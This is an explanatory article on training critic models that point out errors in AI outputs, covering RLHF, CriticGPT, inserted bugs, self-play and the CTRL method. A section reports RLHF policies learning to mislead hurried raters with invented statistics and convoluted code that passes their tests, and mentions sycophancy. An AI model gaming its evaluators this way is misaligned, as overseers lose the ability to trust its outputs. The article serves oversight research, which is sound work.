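# Critic models: training AI systems to point out errors in AI outputs, and the evidence that they help

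## What is a critic model, and why would a reviewer need one?

A critic model is an AI system that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The task may be a programming problem, a question about a long document or a request for a summary. The answer usually comes from another AI model or a copy of the critic. Critics are one method of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for scalable oversight.

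Reviewers need help finding errors because developers use their judgments to train language models. Reviewers compare outputs, and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer. If they overlook an error, training doesn't penalise the model for it, and if the flawed answer is also more polished, training favours it.

### From raters' choices to a model's behaviour

The model whose answers people are checking, and often training, is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a piece of text.

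Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy in three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then pay raters (also called annotators, labelers or contractors) to grade or compare its answers, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a single number. Finally, the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

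The usual recipe for fitting the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, treats each choice as a noisy reading of a difference in quality:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that answer A reads well but has a subtle error, that B is correct but plain, and that seven raters in ten choose A. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(7/3), about 0.85, and reinforcement learning then makes answers like A more common. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study of critics, that a policy might learn answers that "look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed".

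Developers may not notice when this happens. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the raters' choices in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered the standard accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points. But the policy learns from the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved in a small model once 16% of the choices were wrong, and in a larger model once 33% were. Wrong labels did far more damage on close calls than on easy pairs, and pairs with subtle errors are presumably close calls.

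RLHF is now only one part of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward the policy for passing the check, so the errors that raters miss matter less. But no such program exists for an essay, a research plan or a security review.

### An experiment on misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between what is correct and what raters approve. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could check people's verdicts. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short Python programs.

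For the question-answering task, the team trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from users' votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot showed that people mostly ran two or three simple tests on each program, so the team rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

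They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
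|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters were not making less effort. After RLHF, the question-answering policy supported wrong answers with invented statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programming policy wrote tangled code that passed every test a rater tried. One such program passed 27% of the dataset's full tests. The earlier, more readable program passed 58%, but raters found its fault at once. When Wen and colleagues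 rewarded true correctness instead, the policy improved and its errors fooled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, and that the policy received only its first 482 tokens, which left out the information needed for the answer in some 86–88% of cases. Without that information, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly and can only be rewarded for being persuasive. When they reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer base model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore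 explains why the policy failed to learn, but perhaps not all of the original effect.

They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the design by arguing that many training set-ups truncate text and that raters short of time cannot check long sources. That seems a fair description of some raters, but not of a careful developer. The human measurements remain good evidence that people in a hurry approve well-argued wrong answers, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

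Everyone in this dispute accepts that the incentive exists, and other work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers that got the evaluator's top rating to above 80%. It also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language more frequent in a simulated marketplace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence on sycophancy, a related fault in which models tell users what they want to hear, is mostly observational and often doesn't establish whether the reward model or the training algorithm causes it.

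### What a critic takes in and writes

Saunders and colleagues write the critic's job as Q, A → C, meaning that the critic takes a question and an answer and produces a critique, which is one or more claims about what is wrong with the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues kept this definition in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) for CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained with RLHF to review code. Each of CriticGPT's comments is attached to a quotation from the answer, so the reader knows where to look.

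One of their examples starts from a request for a Python function that opens a file, given its path, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. The request comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, who found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think it secure. ChatGPT's function, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) prints, converts both paths to absolute form and then makes this check:

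```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

The function looks right and passes the obvious tests. It rejects `/etc/passwd`, and it also rejects `/safedir/../etc/passwd` because converting the path to absolute form removes the two dots. But `startswith()` compares characters, not directories, so the function accepts `/safedir_private/keys.txt` because that path begins with `/safedir`.

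CriticGPT quoted this line and called the check insecure because users could bypass it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". A symlink, or symbolic link, is a directory entry that points to a file elsewhere. CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. A rater unfamiliar with the problem can now confirm it in a minute by trying one path.

Human experts make the same mistake. OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, included the same check in its guide to preventing such attacks. OpenStack's *Docs* bug report shows the check approving a file in `/home/admin` when the permitted directory was `/home/ad`. The corrected code in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* uses `commonpath`, but first resolves symbolic links with a separate function, `realpath`. CriticGPT's comment identified both problems, but its suggested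 repair fixes only the one with similar names. The diagnosis is enough for a rater grading the answer, but someone fixing the code would need a more complete repair.

### What a critic is not

A reward model would give the file-access function a single score, possibly a high one, without showing where to look. A verifier judges whether an answer is correct. The simplest kind outputs only "incorrect", so the reader has to work out why. A verifier that also names the errors it found is a critic as well. Process reward models fall in between, because they mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, in Lambert's account, which locates an error without explaining it.

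Reinforcement learning also has an older and unrelated use of the word. In actor-critic methods the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value function, a model that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and each $r$ is a later reward. (Some versions give distant rewards less weight.) The training algorithm subtracts this forecast from the reward that the answer actually earned, to see whether the answer did better or worse than expected. The forecast is a number for each token, and nobody reads it as advice. The two senses can meet in one project, because PPO, the algorithm that trained CriticGPT, normally uses a value function of this kind.

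### Checking an error and finding it

A critic is useful to a reviewer only if checking a reported error is easier than finding it unaided. Saunders and colleagues state this as a key assumption and give the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find.

They also built a test task on which the assumption clearly holds. A 3-SAT problem is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables, some of them negated, with "or". The solver must choose true or false for every variable so that every clause is true. Their printed example has nine variables, so there are 512 possible assignments. The proposed answer makes g true and f and a false. The critique is a single clause that this answer doesn't satisfy, "not g, or f, or a". A reader can check it by looking up three values and ignoring the rest of the formula. A valid critique proves the answer wrong, but if the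 critic offers none, a reader who wants to be sure the answer is right must still check every clause.

Suppose a forty-page report argues that a project will pay for itself, and its final figure is the product of ten estimates, each a tenth too high. The figure is 2.6 times too large, but no single estimate is wrong enough to look like a mistake. A critic can write "the estimates are consistently optimistic", but the reader must check all ten sources to find out whether that is true, which takes nearly as much work as reviewing the argument. McAleese and colleagues say that they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, and OpenAI adds that some tasks may be too complex even for an expert with a model's help.

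A critic's plausible but false complaints about a long document can also be hard for a reader to answer efficiently. A similar problem arises in debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that debate fails as a form of oversight if an honest debater cannot efficiently answer bad-faith arguments.

### Scoring a critic

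Suppose a program has five errors that matter, and a critic makes eight claims about it. Four of the claims describe four of the errors. Three describe errors that do not exist, called invented errors here and hallucinated bugs in many papers. The last is that a variable has an unhelpful name. This is a nitpick, a true comment too minor to be worth the reader's time.

Recall is the share of the real errors that the critic reported, here four out of five, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real, here four out of eight, or 50%, if the nitpick counts as a wasted claim, and five out of eight if it counts as a true one. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how nitpicks were counted. Neither measure is enough alone, because a critic that objects to every line has perfect recall, and one that reports a single glaring error has perfect precision but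 a recall of 20%. Measuring recall also requires a full list of the real errors, which nobody has for an ordinary answer, so researchers often insert bugs themselves and count how many a critic finds.

### Who uses the critique

A critique can go to a judge, either a person or another model, who reads it alongside the answer and then grades the answer. The answer doesn't change, and the aim is a more accurate grade. A critique can also go to the policy, which uses it to write a revised answer. Saunders and colleagues write this as Q, A, C → A. If the critique invents an error, a judge who checks the claim can reject it after losing some time, but a policy that accepts it may break a correct answer.

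## How is a critic trained from human comments and ratings?

Saunders and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to criticise answers, and found its critiques surprisingly helpful even though it hadn't been trained as a critic. To get better critiques, OpenAI researchers have described two ways of training a model on human work. In 2022 they paid people to write critiques and trained a model to imitate those critiques. In 2024 they paid people to rank critiques and trained a model to write ones that would rank highly.

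### Imitating written critiques

The 2022 study used topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. Raters wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries of this kind on over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. For most passages, they also asked about a topic the passage doesn't cover, so the right answer is empty.

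Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on several related tasks at once. The examples below are based on one of theirs, a story about a king who never gives orders. The story's last words, "Minecraft Steve", reveal that his kingdom is in a video game.

| Task | Input → output | Example output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Q → A | The setting is a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
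| Say whether an answer is flawed | Q, A → yes or no | Yes | 31,279 |
| Critique the answer | Q, A → C | It should mention the video game | 15,277 |
| Judge whether a critique is helpful | Q, A, C → yes or no | Yes | 41,724 |
| Revise the answer | Q, A, C → A | The setting is a medieval kingdom in Minecraft | 14,323 |

The team removed the critique from half of the revision examples so that the model also learned to improve an answer without one. The training set also included 19,194 critiques from an earlier stage of the project, when raters worked on general summaries and questions.

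Most of these tasks need a model's output, so the team collected the data in rounds. Raters first wrote questions and summaries, and the team trained a model on them. Raters then read that model's summaries, scored each from 1 to 7, and wrote critiques of its faults, roughly in order of importance. Each critique had to make one specific point, so "this answer could be better" was not acceptable, and raters graded its severity from minor to critical. They often also rewrote the summary to fix each fault. They had to write at least one critique for any score below 7, and a summary with no critiques counted as free of flaws, so the yes-or-no labels for the second task took no extra work.

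In the last round, a model trained on all the earlier data wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and raters marked the helpful ones. Judging a critique is presumably quicker than writing one, which may be why the judgments outnumber the human-written critiques by nearly three to one.

The team trained the model with supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the passage, question and answer as input, but training adjusts only its predictions of the words that a person wrote. From a critique example, it learns to produce the critique but not the faulty summary. The team trained one model on everything because, if the same model writes the summaries and the critiques, the critic should have all the knowledge that the writer has.

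The fourth task gives the critic a way to rank its own comments. After reading a question, an answer and a critique, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the team turned two of these probabilities into a helpfulness score:

$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. Scores can rank many critiques that a plain yes-or-no answer would leave tied. The team could show reviewers a sorted list, or sample several critiques and keep the best, as they did in their experiments on revising answers.

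Applying the same formula to the second task gives the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to have a flaw. A developer needs this estimate because the critic produces a critique whether or not there is a flaw. Every critique it was trained on followed the word "Yes", so it will criticise even a perfect summary if told to.

The trained model's critiques were helpful more often than InstructGPT's but much less often than the raters' own. The team acknowledged that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to make a criticism that no rater would have written. The model also did not report every flaw it could detect. Choosing the better of two summaries by the model's yes-or-no score worked better than choosing by how severe its critiques were, and larger models did not close this gap. The gap depends on the task, since critiques did better than scores on two of the team's four artificial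 tasks, addition and reading comprehension.

### Ranking critiques of code with known bugs

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues kept the critic's task but applied it to programming and used RLHF instead of imitation. They took questions and answers from the pipeline that produced ChatGPT's training data, and selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python.

For most of the training data, a rater edited the code in an answer to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. Saunders and colleagues had done something similar on a smaller scale, asking raters to write misleading summaries and a critique of the hidden flaw in each.

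The rater also tested each bug against an existing critic. The critic reviewed the altered code three times and was supposed to miss the bug at least once. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The team replaced the critic twice during the project. Raters tested some of the bugs against ChatGPT and many of the others against an early CriticGPT.

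The same rater then compared four critiques of the damaged code. Models had written three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the rater's own description of the bug. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented error, how concise it was and how good it was compared with the others. Raters tended to score their own descriptions generously, though they sometimes judged a model's critique to be better.

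The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, so it scores critiques instead of answers. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the critic. PPO makes critiques that score better than expected more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model. In most of the published results, CriticGPT also uses Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many candidate critiques and picks among them.

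### Why damage the answers first?

Suppose a rater is comparing two critiques of an ordinary program. One alleges an obscure fault in a library the rater has never used, while the other makes three small, clear and correct points. The rater can't easily check the first critique and doesn't know whether both missed something worse, so the choice may come down to style. Many ordinary answers also have no serious error, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding serious errors.

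Inserting a bug into the code gives raters a known error to check for in each critique. To measure the effect, McAleese and colleagues gave the same critiques to more than one rater. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When choosing the better of two critiques overall, they often disagreed about ordinary low-rated code, but agreed significantly more about code with a described bug.

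McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any inserted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The team suspects that disagreement between raters produced a poorer reward model. That is plausible, but the test was limited because GPT-4 did the grading and the team reported no results from human graders for these critics. Most of the project's data came from code with inserted bugs, so if the team dropped those examples, the critics also had much less data to learn from.

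### How much did the training add?

Bigger models are usually better critics, so McAleese and colleagues compared the effect of critic training with that of model size. They measured how often GPT-4-family models of different sizes missed inserted bugs, both with ordinary ChatGPT training and a prompt asking for a critique, and with critic training. Larger models missed fewer bugs in both cases, but critic training lowered the miss rate at every size. Extrapolating the trend for the prompted models suggested that they would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many bugs as the trained critic.

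The team called this extrapolation naive, and it goes well beyond the sizes they tested. It also covers only inserted bugs, which the critic had trained on. On natural bugs, which people had found in real ChatGPT answers, the critic without the search procedure could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. It had become more cautious, making fewer claims but getting a larger share of them right, and it had received less training overall than the production version of ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, it had better precision and recall on natural bugs. Critic training therefore helped with these bugs too, but there is no compute estimate for them.

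### Inserted errors differ from natural ones

People insert the bugs that occur to them, which differ from the mistakes models make. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones in their data and harder for people to catch. Part of the difference in difficulty comes from selection, because the comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already noticed. But the critic also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

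They also checked whether the edits left obvious signs of tampering, by training classifiers to tell whether somebody had altered a program. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that there was no easy clue. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

A later experiment shows that training on inserted errors can go wrong even when they closely resemble natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to correct themselves on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones in a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step.

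They designed the wrong steps by studying the mistakes of models trained only on correct solutions. For multiplication, they drew 10,000 artificial errors at each point where one of these models had gone wrong, and over 95% of the time the draws included the exact mistake that it had made. Even so, what the models learned from artificial errors mostly failed to carry over:

| Model and task | Artificial errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
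|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The last row is the exception among the combinations they tested, and even there the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of these cases it repeated the original mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context, so training on the right set of errors is not enough if they appear in the wrong places. These were models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters correcting their own work, and a separate critic might not be prone to the same errors. The result is a reason to test any critic on natural errors, even if its training errors look realistic.

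### Letting models make the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested that bugs inserted by models might be closer to the ones that models naturally make. However, simply asking a model for a bug works poorly. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had left comments such as "Here is the bug" beside the bugs it inserted. The paper's solution was to fine-tune a model on typical human mistakes and have it write only the change to the program rather than the whole faulty version.

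The same tendency appears outside programming. *FLAWS* (2025) describes using models to insert errors into 623 scientific papers. In early trials, the models sometimes made superficial or stylistic changes, until the prompt required a flaw in the paper's central ideas that a reader could detect from the text alone. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight, human experts reviewed the models' attempts and sometimes rewrote them. This keeps quality up but brings back much of the human work.

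In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collected bugs that a coding agent introduced by accident. They asked the agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, to add a new feature to an existing project without breaking anything. Whenever it broke one of the project's tests, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same agent to introduce bugs on purpose.

Most of the deliberate bugs were of two types, while the accidental ones had a mix of types close to that in human-written code. The accidental bugs were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4, which had made them, repaired 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones. A model trained on repairs of accidental bugs did 2% better on real software problems than one trained on about twice as many repairs of deliberate bugs.

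Sonwane and colleagues trained models to fix bugs and did not train a critic, but their method gives critic developers natural errors with known symptoms, which they lack. The method works only where a project has good tests, and a failing test shows that something broke but not why. The accidental bugs are also atypical in at least one way, since the changes that introduced them touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the fixes in a standard benchmark of real bugs.

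In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead turned inserting errors into a contest between two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a solution as a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the solution so far, writes a short critique of the latest step and judges that step right or wrong.

Another model, rather than a person, checks that the rewritten step is really wrong. It finishes the solution several times from each version of the step, and the pair counts only if it succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. Both then train on the results.

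After two rounds, the critic judged 77.7% of steps correctly on ProcessBench, a set of solutions that people have marked step by step, up from 70.8% before the contest. So some of what it learned from inserted errors carried over. Results on DeltaBench, which has longer chains of reasoning, were mixed for a tool meant to find errors. The critic's average accuracy across correct and wrong steps rose from 54.9% to 60.5% because it accepted many more correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%), but it caught fewer wrong ones (52.8%, down from 64.0%).

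The generator and critic also have to stay closely matched. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on games against a generator that won only 13.2% of the time, its ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using games in which the generator won 32.5% of the time brought the score to its final 77.7%. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which applies a similar contest to false statements, reports that the detector soon stops learning anything new from the generator's output. The remedy is to repeat the rounds so that the generator adapts to the improved detector.

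### Checking the explanation as well as the verdict

The reward in Chen and colleagues' contest depends on the critic's verdict on whether a step is right or wrong, not on its explanation. Training data built from human marks can also leave the explanation unchecked. *DeepCritic* (2025) starts with mathematical solutions in which people have marked every step as right or wrong. A model critiques each step and then writes a second, more thorough critique, which gives it a chance to correct a first verdict that disagreed with the human mark. The merged critiques become training data. Marking a step takes much less work than writing a comment, but the mark can be used to check only the verdict.

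In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often generative reward models write a flawed critique when their verdict is right. These models read two answers, critique both and name the better one. Developers usually reward them for naming the answer that people preferred, but with only two options, a model can often be right by luck or for a trivial reason. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 34%. The team found almost no mismatch in mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to reach by accident.

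A critique counted as "flawed" here if another model compared it with a human comment on the same answers and found too little overlap in their main points, so a valid criticism that the person had not made could count as flawed. Even so, on 49 examples that the team labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched the hand labels 92% of the time when it made this comparison, but only 73% of the time when it assessed the critiques without a human comment.

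The team therefore kept the reward for a correct choice and added a bonus when the critique's main points overlapped enough with the human ones. Both models they trained this way chose more accurately than models rewarded for the choice alone.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected the human comments. More than 7,000 people took part, and they were not allowed to use language models. For each answer, three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful it was. The team kept the three comments that agreed most, because an outlier usually turned out to be mistaken. The comments cover 81,642 answers. Other people then rewrote 14,461 of the answers to follow the comments. The team trained one model on the comments and another on the rewrites. The rewriting model often learned to copy the original answer unchanged, probably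 because human editors leave most words alone, so the team had to teach it separately that an unchanged answer is a bad edit.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether imitation works better with comments on this scale than it did in 2022. It tested two generative reward models, using 12,000 examples with comments from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 that recorded only which answer was better. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

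| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitate the human comments | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward the correct choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Also reward similarity to human comments | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Also reward covering a checklist drawn from comments | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made the smaller model slightly worse. The comparison is not quite fair, because imitation could use only the 12,000 commented examples while the methods below it used all 60,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues' similarity reward added almost nothing here to rewarding the choice alone. The checklists added about three points on the same data.

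To make the checklists, a large model turned each human comment into a list of points that a good critique should cover. A smaller model learned to write such lists for examples that had no comment. During training, a checker marks each point as covered correctly (m), missing (u) or misstated (e), and the critique earns a score that combines precision and recall:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The score counts only if the model also chose the better answer. When every attempt at an example fails, the model gets the checklist and the marks, but not the right choice, and tries again.

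The checklist reward model also produced a better policy than the choice-only model when each was used for training. Li and colleagues started from a policy that scored 15.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training against the choice-only model raised its score to 19.2, and training against the checklist model raised it to 21.4.

A checklist is still limited by the comments it is built from, so a critic earns nothing for finding a real error that the checklist leaves out. This problem doesn't arise with inserted bugs, which are known even if no reviewer would have found them. The formula also counts only mistakes about the listed points, so a critique that covers all five correctly and then adds three invented errors still scores a perfect 1.

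## Can a critic be trained by whether its advice works?

Some researchers avoid the limits of human comments by training critics without them. They give the critique to the policy, which revises its answer, and they reward the critic if the revised answer is correct. When a program can check answers, this method needs no raters, and a critic can be rewarded for finding an error that nobody had noticed.

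Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to programming and called their method CTRL. The policy reads a problem and writes a program. The critic reads both and writes a critique, the policy writes a revised program y, and a computer runs y against the problem's tests. Training adjusts the critic's parameters, θ, to maximise the average result:

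$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$$

R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the critic. The method needs only text from the policy, so a developer could train a critic for a commercial model whose parameters are secret. Once trained, the critic needs only the problem and the program, not the tests.

Each critique has three parts: an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". When the policy can revise several times, it stops as soon as the verdict is "correct".

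### Stage one: hints that the critic later loses

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does sometimes. Xie and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model, as both policy and critic. Before training, its critiques rarely turned a failing program into a working one, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen.

In the first stage, the critic therefore sees a hint based on what happened when the program ran. If the program passed some of the tests, the hint includes the input, expected output and actual output of a test. If it crashed, the hint includes the code responsible and the error message. If it failed every test, the hint is to briefly advise starting again, and if it passed every test, to give brief praise. The team instructed the critic to use the hint without mentioning it, and threw out critiques that mentioned it anyway.

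The team then fine-tuned the critic on these critiques with the hints removed, so it had to learn to reach the same conclusions by reading the code. Its verdicts improved, but its advice did not raise the policy's overall success rate. With this advice, the policy repaired more programs than before but also broke more working ones.

### Stage two: comparing critiques of the same program

In the second stage, the critic writes a group of critiques of one program, the policy revises the program once for each critique, and the tests score each revision. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns the scores into a training signal by comparing each with the rest of its group:

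$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

A is called the advantage. A positive value makes a critique more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a faulty program and only the first leads to a revision that passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first critique has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. If two of the four had worked, each of those two would have had an advantage of 1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four work or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. Xie and colleagues used groups of eight critiques, with four different programs for each problem.

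The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm behind CriticGPT, but its value function gave unstable forecasts of how well a critique would do. They suggest that a critique's success depends on all its parts together, which makes it hard to credit any one part. GRPO replaces the forecast with the group's average. Like PPO, it limits the size of each update, and a penalty also keeps the critic from drifting too far from its starting point.

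### Two numbers that describe revision

A critic can help by getting wrong answers fixed, and do harm by getting right answers changed. Xie and colleagues describe this with two probabilities: k, the chance that a right answer stays right after revision, and f, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a share p of answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

$$p_{\text{next}} = kp + f(1-p)$$

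A strong critic with k = 0.9 and f = 0.3 raises a policy that starts at 10% to 36% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9). The table continues this calculation and adds the team's example of a weak critic.

| Critic | Start | After one round | After two | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 10% | 36% | 51.6% | 75% |
| k = 0.7, f = 0.15 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 33% |

The share of correct answers, p, stops changing when each round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens at p = f/(1 − k + f). For the strong critic, this is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. This limit doesn't depend on the starting share, so a critic that helps a poor policy can harm a good one. With the weak critic, a policy that starts at 50% drops to 42.5% after one round and continues towards 33%.

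Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They had no trained critic and just asked each question again. Their predictions for the next few rounds, based on k and f measured in a single round, closely matched the results. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the models still reached the same final accuracy.

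### What CTRL achieved

The main test was CodeContests, a collection of hard competition problems. In the table, "fixed" and "broken" are shares of all the problems, so the success rate in each row is 7.88% plus the fixed share minus the broken share.

| Critic for Qwen2.5-Coder | Success | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Itself, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After stage one | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
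| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| After both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| After both stages, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
| After both stages, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

In stage two, the critic learned in large part to avoid breaking working programs. Advice from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, led to slightly more repairs than the trained critic's advice but broke more than twice as many working programs. An untrained Qwen critic also reached 11.76% when it could see the test results, so training helped the critic about as much as seeing those results did.

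The two-number account overestimates the gains from later rounds in this case. The trained critic's first-round k of about 0.89 and f of about 0.05 would take the policy to 17.8% after three rounds and 22% after five, but it reached only 15.2% and 16.2%. The account treats all wrong programs as equally fixable, but the first round presumably repairs the easy ones and leaves the hard ones. Revision also stops for good when the critic passes a faulty program as correct.

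The gains were smaller on easier problems. One round with the trained critic raised the success rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+, which tests basic programming.

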